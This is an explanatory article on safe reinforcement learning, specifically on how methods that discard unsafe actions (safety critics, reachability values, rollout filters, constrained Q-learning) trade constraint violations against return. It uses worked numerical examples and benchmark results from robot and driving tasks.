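# Discarding unsafe actions in safe reinforcement learning: fewer constraint violations and the cost in return

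## Reward, constraints and what counts as an unsafe action

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent must also obey constraints, such as not hitting people or not leaving a marked area, ideally while it is learning as well as afterwards. One family of methods estimates which actions are unsafe and discards them, either by leaving them out of the calculations that improve the agent's behaviour or by stopping the agent from carrying them out. This should prevent accidents, but it may also discard actions the agent needs to do its job well. How often that happens depends a good deal on the definition of "unsafe".

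### A robot that has to reach a goal

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely used set of simulated test tasks. Its simplest robot, Point, drives on a flat floor. In the Goal task, Point has to reach a green circle and should stay off patches of floor that lie between it and the circle.

At every time step, the robot's state includes its position, its speed, and the locations of the circle and the bad patches. The agent gets sensor readings that reveal most of this. It then takes an action, here a pair of numbers between −1 and 1, one for driving and one for turning. Because the numbers can take any value in that range, it is impossible to list all the actions and remove the bad ones, which is a large part of the technical difficulty in continuous control.

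In Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* task, the robot receives a reward after each action. The task's documentation page defines this reward as β × (previous distance to the goal − current distance), where β is a scaling constant, plus a bonus whenever the robot reaches the goal. The goal then moves to a new place, and the episode continues until it reaches 1,000 steps. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode. Many algorithms discount later rewards by a factor γ per step; with γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

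The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. Most algorithms also train a reward critic, a second network that estimates the return that follows an action in a state. Policy improvement is the training step that changes the policy to make actions with better-than-average estimates more probable.

Nothing described so far keeps the robot off the bad patches. Without discounting, the distance rewards between one goal and the next add up to the same total whichever route the robot takes, but a detour leaves less time to earn arrival bonuses. An agent that maximises return will therefore drive straight across the patches whenever that is quicker.

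The obvious way to discourage unsafe actions is to subtract a penalty from the reward, but the size of the penalty is hard to get right. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) tested fixed penalties on a four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower region. With a penalty weight of 1 the robot heavily violated the constraint, and with a weight of 5 it never learned to earn any reward. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) argued against penalties in general, because a designer cannot compute the right weight from a safety requirement before training, and even a weight that eventually yields a safe policy does not prevent accidents during training. It proposed keeping reward and safety separate.

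### Cost budgets and zero-violation rules

The usual way of keeping them apart is the constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the setting just described: states, actions, rewards, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The constrained version adds a cost, a separate signal that is typically 1 on a step that breaches the constraint and 0 otherwise, and a budget d. The problem becomes:

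maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, J(π) is its expected return, and C(π) is its expected cumulative cost. If there are several kinds of cost, each can have its own budget.

Ray and colleagues set the cost limit d to 25 in their experiments, with episodes of 1,000 steps and a cost of at most 1 per step, and Ji and colleagues used the same limit. A policy can therefore spend 2.5% of its steps (25 of 1,000) in forbidden areas and still satisfy the constraint. Because the limit applies to the average over episodes, a policy also satisfies it with 39 episodes that have no unsafe steps and one in which all 1,000 steps are unsafe, since the average cost is 1,000 / 40 = 25.

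Theoretical treatments often discount the cost as well, whereas the benchmark budget of 25 applies to undiscounted episode totals. With γ = 0.99, if a steady 2.5% of steps are unsafe, the discounted cost over an endless run is only about 2.5. A discounted budget of 25 would therefore allow a quarter of all steps to be unsafe.

Any such budget is unsuitable for some systems. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) objects that a budget allows rare catastrophes, and instead requires the probability of ever entering a failure state to be exactly zero. This is formally the same problem with d = 0, because costs are never negative and so their average can be zero only if a breach has zero probability. A budget of 25 is much looser. A policy with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a breach at each step has an expected cost of 1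 per 1,000-step episode, well within that budget, but a 63% chance of at least one breach in the episode.

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) takes a middle position, requiring the system to avoid failure with probability at least 1 − δ over a limited number of steps. It allows for random disturbances of unlimited size, under which nobody can guarantee safety forever.

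How much return is lost by discarding unsafe actions depends on whether the constraint is a budget or a zero-violation rule. A budget applies to a whole policy rather than to single actions, so with d = 25 the best policy may well cross the corner of a bad patch when that saves enough time. A method that discards every such action stays well within the budget but earns less return than the budget would have allowed. Under a zero-violation rule, the shortcut was never allowed, so discarding it loses nothing. Part of the return that discarding appears to lose is therefore due to enforcing a stricter rule than the budget.

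### Unsafe now, or unsafe later

Some actions violate the constraint immediately, as when the robot drives onto the patch. Others violate nothing at the time but make a later violation unavoidable. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car travelling at 80 km/h one metre from the curb. The car has not hit anything yet, but even full braking will not stop it in time.

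Suppose the car can avoid an obstacle only by braking, at 8 metres per second squared, and its controller acts ten times a second. From 80 km/h it needs about 30.9 metres to stop. If it brakes hard 32 metres from an obstacle, it stops with about a metre to spare. If it holds its speed for one more step instead, it covers 2.2 metres and has 29.8 left, which is too little. Even with full braking from then on, it hits the obstacle about 2.3 seconds later at roughly 15 km/h. The unsafe action was holding speed at 32 metres, but the cost signal stays at zero for more than twenty further steps while the car brakes as hard as it can.

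*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) calls a state like the one at 29.8 metres irrecoverable because, although it is not itself a violation, every possible sequence of actions from it leads to one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) calls such a state a "dead-end". *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2024) defines an action as safe if it leads to a state that is neither unsafe nor irrecoverable.

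Oh and colleagues extend this to environments with randomness. They start from the largest set of non-failure states within which some policy can keep the agent forever. The safe action set in a state contains the actions for which every possible next state is in that larger set of states, so one bad outcome, however improbable, rules out an action. If disturbances can be arbitrarily large, there may be no safe action, so practical methods instead treat an action as unsafe when its estimated danger exceeds a risk threshold. An unsafe action is therefore one that breaches the constraint immediately or leads to a state from which a breach is unavoidable or too likely. The estimate of danger usually comes from a safety critic, which predicts future cost or the chance of failure much as the reward critic predicts future reward.

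In an irrecoverable state the safe action set is empty, so a method that only deletes unsafe actions has nothing left to choose from and needs a fallback. For example, hard braking at 29.8 metres is unsafe by definition, though it is plainly the best action.

The other concerns how far ahead a method must look. *Imagining the Near Future* assumes that a violation follows within some fixed number of steps after the agent enters an irrecoverable state. For the car that number is about 23, so a method that looked only ten steps ahead would allow the fatal action. Sue and colleagues do not make this assumption.

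Papers in this literature use "safe" in different ways. Eisele and colleagues follow viability theory, a branch of mathematics about staying inside a permitted region, and call every state that is not a failure "safe", even one in which a car can no longer avoid crashing. They call a state "viable" if the agent can still avoid failure from it. Sue and colleagues use "safe" only for these viable states. A claim that an agent "stayed in safe states" can therefore mean either that it had not yet failed or that it could also still avoid failure.

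### Four counts with similar names

Suppose a safety filter checks each action a policy proposes during a training run of 100,000 steps and replaces those that look unsafe. If the policy proposes 3,000 unsafe actions and the filter catches 2,900, the robot executes the other 100. The number of constraint violations during training could still be smaller or larger than 100. An action that was unsafe only because it was too risky may cause no violation, while a single unsafe action may send the robot into an unavoidable slide across forbidden floor, violating a constraint at every step. Violations by the finished policy in testing are counted separately, and there might be none.

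Papers report any of these counts as "safety", though they can differ widely. Earlier work cited by Oh and colleagues found that a policy trained without knowledge of its filter may keep attempting unsafe actions and triggering the override. Such an agent executes no unsafe actions while the filter is in place, but the fourth count may be very different if the filter is removed at test time.

Violations during training deserve more attention than they usually get. Ray and colleagues recommend reporting the cost rate, which is the total cost during training divided by the total number of steps, alongside the cost of the final policy. Their budget corresponds to a cost rate of 0.025. They trained the Point and Car robots for 10 million steps, so a run that kept exactly to that rate would contain 250,000 unsafe steps, which is harmless in a simulator. They acknowledge that a run whose costs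 vary widely can have the same cost rate as a steady one.

The unit for counting violations also varies. If a breach ends the episode, as it does for one of the comparison agents of Oh and colleagues, an episode contains at most one violation. In the standard Goal task, the episode continues after a breach, so the robot can accumulate hundreds. Under the benchmark's definition, a finished policy violates the constraint only when its average episode cost exceeds the budget. One policy in the tables of Ji and colleagues therefore counts as compliant with an average of 22.87 unsafe steps per episode on the easier Goal task.

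### Safety Gymnasium

Safety Gymnasium is the successor to Safety Gym, the suite that Ray and colleagues released at OpenAI. It runs on MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Its single-agent robots range from Point, through the two-wheeled Car and a Racecar with a steering angle, to the four-legged Ant and Doggo, with eight and twelve joint controls. There are also tasks with camera input, with several agents and with robotic hands. The single-robot tasks that matter most for comparing safety methods are these:

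| Task | What earns reward | What incurs cost |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Getting closer to a goal circle and reaching it | Entering hazard patches; at level 2 also touching or moving fragile vases |
| Button | Reaching and pressing the highlighted button | Hazards, moving objects, pressing a wrong button |
| Push | Moving a box to a goal | Hazards; at level 2 also pillars |
| Circle | Moving fast along a circle | Crossing a boundary that cuts through the circle |
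| Velocity | Running fast | Exceeding a speed limit |

Names such as PointGoal1 combine robot, task and level. Goal has no obstacles at level 0. Level 1 has eight hazards and one vase that carries no cost, while level 2 has ten hazards and ten vases that each carry a cost. The simulator rearranges the layout at the start of every episode, so an agent cannot memorise a safe route. Researchers sometimes adapt the tasks. Oh and colleagues, for example, use a Goal task with a fixed goal, four fixed pillars and a surrounding wall, so counts from it are not comparable with counts from PointGoal1.

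The constraint restricts the robot much more in some tasks than in others. Ji and colleagues ran PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores cost. On PointGoal1, it averaged about 48 unsafe steps per episode, so meeting a limit of 25 only requires cutting violations by about half. On the Ant speed task, its average cost was 944. That task rewards the same speed that the constraint penalizes, so no method can meet the limit without slowing the robot down.

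### Two comparison methods that discard nothing

Lagrangian methods subtract cost from reward with a weight, λ, which rises during training when the policy exceeds its cost limit and falls when the policy is below it. After each round, λ becomes λ + α(C(π) − d), or zero if that is negative, where α is a step size, C(π) is the policy's cost per episode and d is the limit. With α = 0.01 and a limit of 25, a policy that costs 65 per episode raises λ by 0.4, and one that costs 15 lowers it by 0.1. This penalizes unsafe actions but never forbids them, and the weight can adjust too slowly. In experiments by Achiam and colleagues, a simulated Ant stayed roughly within its limit until it learned to run, at around iteration 350, when its costs rose faster than the weight could follow. Starting with a very high weight kept their Point robot within the limit but could greatly reduce its return. Lagrangian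 methods offer assurance only about the policy at the end of training, and only if training converges. Ji and colleagues also found that costs swung around the limit, and that the swings shrank when a PID controller, a standard feedback device from engineering, set the weight.

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), introduced by Achiam and colleagues in 2017, tries to respect the budget at every update. Among policies close to the current one whose estimated cost is within d, it looks for the one with the best estimated return. If approximation errors have already pushed the policy over the limit and no nearby policy satisfies the estimated constraint, CPO takes a recovery step that reduces cost and ignores reward. A theorem bounds the discounted cost after an update by d + √(2δ)·γ·ε / (1 − γ)², where δ limits how far the policy may move and ε is the most that choosing one action with the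 new policy instead of the current one changes expected future cost in any state. This guarantee is weak, because with the settings of Ji and colleagues, δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the extra term is about 1,400ε, while a policy that breaches the constraint on every step has a discounted cost of only 100. Achiam and colleagues reported that CPO stayed close to its limits in their experiments. On Safety Gym, however, Ray and colleagues found that CPO overshot the limit on nearly every task, which they attribute to approximation errors, while Lagrangian methods roughly kept to it.

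### Where an action can drop out

A method that does discard unsafe actions can do so in the value update, in the policy update, at execution, or in any combination of these. In the value update, the reward critic learns from the reward just received plus its own estimate for a following action, often the best one available. If that best action is unsafe, the method can leave it out, so that a state's estimated value doesn't include the return from a shortcut the agent should not take. In the policy update, the method can ignore unsafe actions when it decides which ones to make more probable. At execution, the agent can sample only from the safe action set, or a safety filter can replace the proposed action before the robot moves. Removal at execution reduces the number of unsafe actions executed from the first step on, provided the estimate of danger is accurate enough by then. Removal from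 an update only changes what the policy proposes later, and until that takes effect the robot can still drive onto the patch.

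## How a learner estimates which actions are unsafe

To discard unsafe actions, a method needs an estimate of how dangerous each action is. The cost signal alone doesn't provide one, because it stays at zero while a car that can no longer stop in time is still rolling towards an obstacle. The learner has to predict future costs, either with a critic trained on past experience or by simulating what would happen next.

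### The probability of failure

The most common kind of safety critic estimates how likely the agent is to fail later. In *Recovery RL* (2020), the critic's output Q(s, a) is the discounted probability that the agent will violate the constraint if it takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy, a definition borrowed from a method called SQRL. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a comparison of safe learning methods for driving, writes out the critic's Bellman equation, which expresses the value of one action through the value of the next:

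Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here c is 1 if the agent is violating the constraint and 0 otherwise, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy picks there, and E is the average over s′ and a′.

Suppose a car takes an action without violating any constraint, so c = 0. In the next state, its policy brakes 80% of the time and holds speed 20% of the time. The critic currently scores braking at 0.05 and holding speed at 0.90, so the average is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.22, and with γ = 0.99 the target is about 0.218. If the critic's old estimate for the car's first action was 0.10, one training update, or backup, moves it part of the way towards 0.218. If the car had been in violation, the target would have been 1, regardless of what happened next. Over many updates, high values spread backwards from failures to the actions that led to them.

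The factor (1 − c) keeps the estimate from exceeding 1. Without it, the estimate for a robot that stayed on a forbidden patch could reach 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, which is not a probability. SafeRL-Kit keeps the factor for this reason, even though it lets episodes continue after a violation.

*MESA* (2021) trains the same critic using only records of a state, an action, a cost of 0 or 1, and the next state. This training requires neither a model of the robot nor a measure of how close the robot came to failing.

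However, the estimate depends on the current policy as well as the action. If the car in the example always braked in the next state, the target would drop from 0.218 to about 0.05. A poor policy early in training therefore makes many recoverable actions look dangerous, and the estimates go out of date whenever the policy changes.

The discount also distorts the probability. *Assured RL* (2020) derives an undiscounted equation whose solution is the true probability of ever violating the constraint. But undiscounted equations can have other solutions. With γ = 1, a critic that outputs 1 for every action satisfies the equation above even if the agent never fails. Setting γ = 0.99 rules this out, because 1 would have to equal 0.99, and leaves only one solution. *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary bellman operator* (2024) still learns a safe-or-unsafe critic without discounting.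 This critic beat a well-known safety critic, but only in preliminary tests on a simple problem.

### The worst margin along the way

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a technique from control theory, replaces the yes-or-no cost with a safety margin h(s), such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The margin is negative in failure states and zero or positive elsewhere. *CrossSafe* (2026) gives the recursion for the reachability value:

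V(s) = min{h(s), max over actions of V(s′)}

V(s) is the lowest margin the agent will ever have from state s onwards, provided it acts as safely as possible.

If an agent's margins over four steps are 4, 2, −1 and 3, their sum is 8, which is positive despite the breach at the third step. The recursion takes the minimum of each step's margin and the next state's value. Worked backwards from the last step, it gives 3, −1, −1 and −1, so the value is negative at the breach and in every earlier state. Because a minimum is negative exactly when at least one of its terms is, V(s) is at least zero if some way of acting avoids failure forever, and negative otherwise.

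An action is safe if it leads to a state whose value is at least zero. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) points out that an agent that starts in such a state and picks only such actions stays in the safe region by induction, because each new state again offers at least one. (That paper reverses the signs, so that positive values mean danger.)

The size of the value also shows how large the safety margin or shortfall is. The car travelling at 80 km/h needs 30.9 metres to stop and is 32 metres from an obstacle. If it brakes now, its worst margin is +1.1 metres. If it holds its speed for another tenth of a second before braking, it will be 1.1 metres short of the distance it needs to stop, so the value is −1.1.

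Like the undiscounted probability, this value is hard to learn directly. The usual remedy is a discounted version, which Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, also build on. Leaving out disturbances, it is:

V(s) = (1 − γ) · h(s) + γ · min{h(s), max over actions of V(s′)}

Discounting mixes some of the present margin into the value, which can flip its sign. If the car holds its speed until it is 29.8 metres away, a crash is unavoidable. But its present margin is still large, so with γ = 0.99 the discounted value is about +1.7, which wrongly counts as safe. With γ = 0.999 the value is about −0.8, which correctly counts as unsafe. Rao and colleagues therefore treat zero as the boundary of the safe set only as γ approaches 1. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026)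 also objects that some recent discounted formulations change what the value means.

Training can start with a low γ and raise it gradually, but Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *λ-Reachability* that each update still passes information about a failure back only one step, using estimates that are unreliable early in training. Their method instead learns from the worst margin over a randomly chosen number of steps. On simulated and real humanoid robots, it located the boundary of the safe set more accurately than one-step updates did.

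To use reachability values, a designer must also be able to define a margin. This is easy when the margin is the distance to a wall, but harder when the danger is that a block might topple over. Learning the values takes a lot of data, and *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, notes that this is a problem when the robot can make only a limited number of attempts.

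### Simulating a fallback

A rollout check tests a proposed action in simulation, so it needs no examples of failures. It simulates taking the action once from the current state and then following a fallback policy, such as full braking. The action passes if the simulated agent reaches a state where it can stay safely, such as standing still, without violating a constraint on the way. If the simulator is exact and the fallback works from the starting state, this rules out violations, because the agent can always carry out the fallback it has just simulated.

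A failed check is weaker evidence, since some other policy might have recovered. With full braking as the fallback, the car may hold its speed until it is about 33 metres from the obstacle. If the fallback brakes only half as hard, the check forbids holding speed from about 64 metres, which is 31 metres sooner.

The check is also only as accurate as the simulation. Rao and colleagues mention that a model's errors compound over a long rollout and that simulating at every step takes computing time. Sue and colleagues warn that a learned model may make unsafe states look safe.

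In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters* (2022), Curi, Lederer and colleagues address both problems by replacing the long rollout with a learned estimate. They train five neural networks to predict the robot's movements and treat any movement within a calibrated uncertainty range as possible. They then train a fallback policy against an imaginary opponent that always picks the worst movement in that range. This gives a pessimistic estimate of the fallback's future cost from any state. At execution, the filter predicts one step ahead and, among the actions that keep this estimated cost below a threshold, picks the one closest to the proposed action.

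The experiments compared the filter with three other methods over 100 episodes of 1,000 steps. In a task of controlling an aircraft's pitch, only the filter avoided all violations, and its return was comparable to the others'. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that had to stay under a speed limit, the filter and a planning method avoided all violations but had slightly lower returns than the methods that broke the limit. The zero counts were partly due to luck or experimental design, because the first ten episodes used random actions to collect data, and these were safe from the given starting positions.

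### From an estimate to a decision

The method discards an action if its estimated risk Q(s, a) exceeds a threshold ε. If Q is an exact reachability value, the natural threshold is zero. If Q is a failure probability, someone has to choose the threshold, and its meaning depends on the discount factor.

Suppose the threshold ε is 0.1. A certain failure T steps away has a value of γ^T, so the threshold catches certain failures up to 229 steps ahead with γ = 0.99, but only up to 21 steps ahead with γ = 0.9. The car at 29.8 metres crashes about 23 steps later, even with full braking. Its value is 0.79 with γ = 0.99 and 0.09 with γ = 0.9, so the threshold would miss this crash with the lower γ. A state with a 9% chance of failing immediately could also have a value of 0.09. A threshold copied from another paper is therefore a different rule unless γ is also the same.

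The risk over a whole episode can exceed ε. If the estimate assumes careful behaviour after the current action, as a fallback check does, the agent can take an action with risk up to ε at every step, and these risks add up.

### Why critics miss dangers

Failures are rare, and they should become rarer as the agent improves. If one step in 1,000 is a failure, a critic that always predicts zero cost is correct on 99.9% of steps. The critic also has few examples of the moments just before a failure, when accurate estimates matter most.

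Underestimates of danger do more harm than their average size suggests, because the filter and policy improvement both select for them. Suppose 1,000 high-reward actions each carry a 20% chance of failure, and the filter discards any action whose estimated chance is above 10%. If the critic wrongly scores 50 of them below 10%, the filter removes the other 950 and lets those 50 through. Shortcuts over forbidden ground usually earn more reward than detours, so policy improvement then shifts the policy towards the shortcuts that the critic has failed to recognise as unsafe. Trying one of them eventually corrects the estimate, but only after a failure. An overestimate may never be corrected, since the agent doesn't try actions it has discarded.

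### Conservative Safety Critics

The best-known response is to overestimate danger on purpose. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, assume that the agent receives only a binary failure signal, that a failure ends the episode, and that the probability of failure per episode should stay below a limit χ. They train the critic to minimise

α · (average Q over the policy's actions, with a minus sign, + average Q over recorded actions) + ½ · (Bellman error)²

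The last term is the ordinary training objective. The first part raises the critic's estimates of danger for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions already in the data. If the policy starts to favour an action the agent has rarely tried, the critic rates it as more dangerous than the evidence suggests. The weight α sets the strength of this effect, though values of 0.05, 0.5 and 5 gave nearly the same performance.

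The learner then uses the critic in two places. In the policy update, the critic's inflated estimates enter a Lagrangian penalty. At execution, the agent draws up to 100 actions from its policy, looking for one with Q ≤ ε, and takes the one with the lowest Q if none qualifies. The threshold is ε = (1 − γ)(χ − the failure rate in the previous round). With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.03 and a previous failure rate of 0.01, ε is 0.0002. If the previous rate was above χ, the threshold is negative. Q is a probability and can't be negative, so no action qualifies and the agent takes the one with the lowest Q.

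Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the failure probability of each updated policy is at most

χ + ζ − Δ / (1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γ · m / (1 − γ)²

Here ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, and Δ is the average overestimate, which lowers the bound. The last term comes from the bound for Constrained Policy Optimization, and m is the largest change in expected risk that the new policy's choice of action can cause.

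With their settings, the last term is again about 1,400m, while overestimation subtracts 100Δ, so Δ must exceed about 14m to cancel it. The proof allows m to be as large as 2, which would require an overestimate of 28, but the critic caps its estimates at 1. The theorem can therefore bound failures near χ only when m is small. The authors also concede that the algorithm breaks the guarantee early in training, when the critic is inaccurate.

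A further theorem bounds the total number of failures. If χ shrinks in proportion to 1/√t over training, the total grows at most in proportion to √T, where T is the number of steps, so four times as much training at most doubles the bound. The bound also grows with the number of states and actions, which is infinite in continuous control. Another result is that a stricter χ slows convergence in reward.

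In the five simulated tasks, a point robot and a car each had to avoid traps, a robot arm had to push a block without toppling it or, in a separate task, without leaving a marked area, and a four-legged robot had to walk without falling. The experiments compared the conservative critic with Constrained Policy Optimization, an unconstrained learner, the same learner with a penalty of 10 per failure, and a safety critic built from an ensemble of 20 networks. With four random seeds per task, the conservative critic's failure rate was up to 50% lower than that of earlier safe exploration methods, and its return was comparable or better.

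Some failures were unavoidable even with the failure limit χ set to 0, because the agent in this setup could learn what failure is only by failing. Average failures fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes, or up to 250,000 steps. Stricter limits led to fewer failures but slower gains in reward. In the car task, starting with 1,000 hand-labelled examples of safe and unsafe states lowered the failure rate further.

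### Does pessimism stall learning?

In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) argue that inflated costs make the critic's estimates nearly the same across actions. A policy update relies on the critic's gradient, which is how its estimate changes with the action. If a gentle turn scores 0.90 and a sharp one 0.91, the agent learns little about which to choose, and a strong penalty on both can stop the policy from improving.

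Bethell and colleagues instead concentrate pessimism where the critic is uncertain, and double it where the predicted cost is also above average. On the CarGoal2 task, they compared each critic's predicted hazards with the true ones. The error in the gradient was 1.95 for the conservative critic, 0.58 for an ordinary one and 0.10 for theirs. But the conservative critic best separated safe from unsafe places, with a contrast error of 0.04, compared with 0.09 for the ordinary critic and 0.08 for theirs. A flat critic may therefore do little harm in a filter, which only checks which side of the threshold an action is on. Flatness matters more in the Lagrangian training they used, where the policy follows the gradient.

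Their results for return and cost per episode are more mixed than the argument suggests:

| Task (cost limit) | Ordinary critic: return / cost | Conservative critic: return / cost | Uncertainty-weighted critic: return / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 (1) | 6.60 / 1.02 | 6.56 / 1.03 | 6.55 / 0.96 |
| CarGoal2 (5) | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
| CarButton1 (5) | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.01 |
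| CarButton2 (5) | 2.48 / 4.04 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
| FetchReach (5) | 1.98 / 3.18 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 3.92 / 3.20 |
| HalfCheetah (0.1) | 3.19 / 0.32 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

The results on FetchReach, a robot-arm task, fit the objection that pessimism stalls learning well. But the conservative critic had a higher return than the ordinary one in four of the six tasks, which suggests that pessimism does not generally stall learning. The uncertainty-weighted critic looks like an improvement on the conservative one, with a higher return in four tasks and a lower cost in five. The spreads are wide, though, and it still exceeded the cost limit in four tasks.

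### A critic with a built-in boundary

The safety filter by Sue and colleagues uses Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the best achievable sum of future rewards, with a safety reward. The agent gets between 0 and 1 for every step outside the unsafe region, with more for staying further away, and a large penalty for entering it. This reward is meant to place the boundary between safe and irrecoverable states at a known value of the estimated sum.

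Discounting would shrink a fixed penalty, so a distant crash might score better than a slightly uncomfortable safe path. The penalty instead grows with the time step t, as 1 / (γ^t · (1 − γ)), which cancels the discount. With γ = 0.99, a crash at any time subtracts 100 from the return measured from the start of the episode, while the safe steps before it add less than 100 in total. In theory, safe states therefore have positive values and irrecoverable states have negative ones, and the filter replaces any action that scores zero or less. A higher threshold makes the filter more cautious, unlike a higher threshold on failure probability.

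Trained networks needed a higher threshold. Sue and colleagues tested the filter on Dubin's car, a simple model of a steered vehicle, which had to reach a goal on the far side of a forbidden circle. Their search for a good threshold settled on 67.38. These are the averages over ten training runs:

| Method | Return | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 46.38 | 1.7% |
| Risk-sensitive policy optimisation | 13.37 | 85.5% |
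| Lagrangian method | 2.84 | 100% |
| Fixed penalty | −2.10 | 100% |
| Safety filter | 7.08 | 100% |

The filter had the highest return of the methods without violations, but only about 15% of the unconstrained return. Comparing it with the unconstrained return is harsh because the shortest route ran through the forbidden circle. Raising the threshold further made the car safer but lowered its return. The filter also worked on policies it had not been trained with. Three of the four, including one that acted at random, had no violations, and the fourth completed 98.8% of its episodes safely.

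The filter needed a threshold of 90 on a real soft robotic limb that had to stay within 30 degrees of vertical. The training simulator was typically off by about 15 degrees, half that limit. The limb stayed within the limit, but Sue and colleagues call the resulting filter very conservative.

### Predicting a fixed number of steps ahead

Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, replace the discounted sum with a prediction of whether the robot will get through the next H steps without falling. After each simulated run, they label every moment yes or no and train the critic on these labels. The critic outputs a probability over a stated period, so a threshold on it is easier to interpret.

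Ju and colleagues compensate for the shortage of failures in several ways. They store unsafe examples separately and draw 80% of each training batch from them, so that the critic can still predict falls once the robot rarely falls. They give an unsafe example less weight the further it is from the fall. They also train five critics to make separate predictions and rely on the more pessimistic ones.

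Tests on a simulated four-legged robot compared critics with horizons of 1, 10, 25 and 50 steps. The best compromise was 25 steps, or half a second. The one-step critic reacted too late. The 50-step critic was harder to train and intervened so often that it lowered the return and sometimes the success rate.

They also compared their critic with SafeFall, an existing fall predictor, on robots that received random pushes:

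| | Receding-horizon critic | SafeFall |
|---|---|---|
| Warning before a fall, flat ground | 30.0 steps | 12.1 steps |
| Warning before a fall, uneven ground | 24.8 steps | 16.8 steps |
| Unsafe cases judged safe, flat ground | 8.0% | 16.8% |
| Unsafe cases judged safe, uneven ground | 17.6% | 24.8% |
| Safe cases judged unsafe, flat ground | 7.4% | 1.6% |
| Safe cases judged unsafe, uneven ground | 6.1% | 1.3% |

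The receding-horizon critic warned earlier and missed fewer falls than the other predictor, but raised more than four times as many false alarms. The absolute error rates should be treated with some caution, because Ju and colleagues also report an overall accuracy of only about 62% for both predictors on flat ground. That is too low to be consistent with the error rates if all the figures describe the same cases. When each predictor guided a safety filter during training, the two did about equally well under random errors in the robot's actions. When the robots were pushed, those with the receding-horizon critic stayed upright more often and earned more return, despite the extra false alarms.

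## Dropping unsafe actions from the value update

Once a learner can recognise unsafe actions, it can leave them out when it estimates how much return a state offers. The clearest case is Q-learning, whose update contains an explicit choice of the best next action. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. Ordinary Q-learning replaces its old estimate Q(s, a) with

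(1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max over all actions a′ of Q(s′, a′))

where the step size α sets how far the estimate moves. Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, changed only the set over which the maximum runs:

(1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max over actions a′ in S(s′) of Q(s′, a′))

S(s′) is the set of safe actions in state s′. A traffic rule, a planner or a safety critic can supply this set. After training, the agent takes the action in S(s) with the highest estimated value.

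### What a late check costs

A simpler approach is to train with the ordinary update and apply the safety check only afterward, when the agent derives its policy from the final value estimates. Kalweit and colleagues show with a small example that this can reduce return.

The agent first chooses between an upper and a lower branch. The lower branch leads to a reward of +2 with no further choices. The upper branch leads to a fork, where one action passes through a forbidden state to a reward of +3 and the other leads safely to +1. All other rewards are zero, and we can ignore discounting.

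Ordinary Q-learning values the fork at 3, the larger of 3 and 1. The upper branch is therefore worth 3 and the lower branch is worth 2, so the agent takes the upper branch and passes through the forbidden state.

With a check at the end, the agent still goes up. The estimates still give the upper branch a value of 3, and the check does not block that branch because the fork has a safe way out. At the fork, the check blocks the route to +3, leaving only +1.

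The constrained update leaves the forbidden action out of the maximum during training, so the fork is worth 1. That value passes back to the start, where the upper branch is now worth 1 and the lower branch is worth 2, so the agent takes the lower branch and collects +2.

| Method | Estimate for upper branch | Estimate for lower branch | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 3 | 2 | 3, with a violation |
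| Check only at the end | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Constrained update | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The constraint itself lowers the return by 1, since no agent that obeys it can get more than 2. The late check lowers it by another 1, which a count of violations would not reveal because both constrained agents have none. A check that looked further ahead wouldn't help either, because the upper branch really is safe. The agent loses return because its estimate for that branch assumes it will later take an action that the check will block. This loss can be arbitrarily large. If the safe exit from the fork gave a reward of −100, the agent with the late check would still go up and receive it.

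### Lane changes on a simulated motorway

Some rules apply over a period of time, such as "no more than two lane changes in ten seconds". For these, Kalweit and colleagues train extra estimates of how many lane changes the agent will make over the next 1, 2, and so on up to H steps. The estimate for h steps is the current step's count plus the (h − 1)-step estimate for the next state, assuming the agent takes its best safe action there. Because the count stops after H steps, it needs no discount, and the designer can set the limit directly in lane changes. Like failure probabilities, however, these estimates depend on the agent's current policy.

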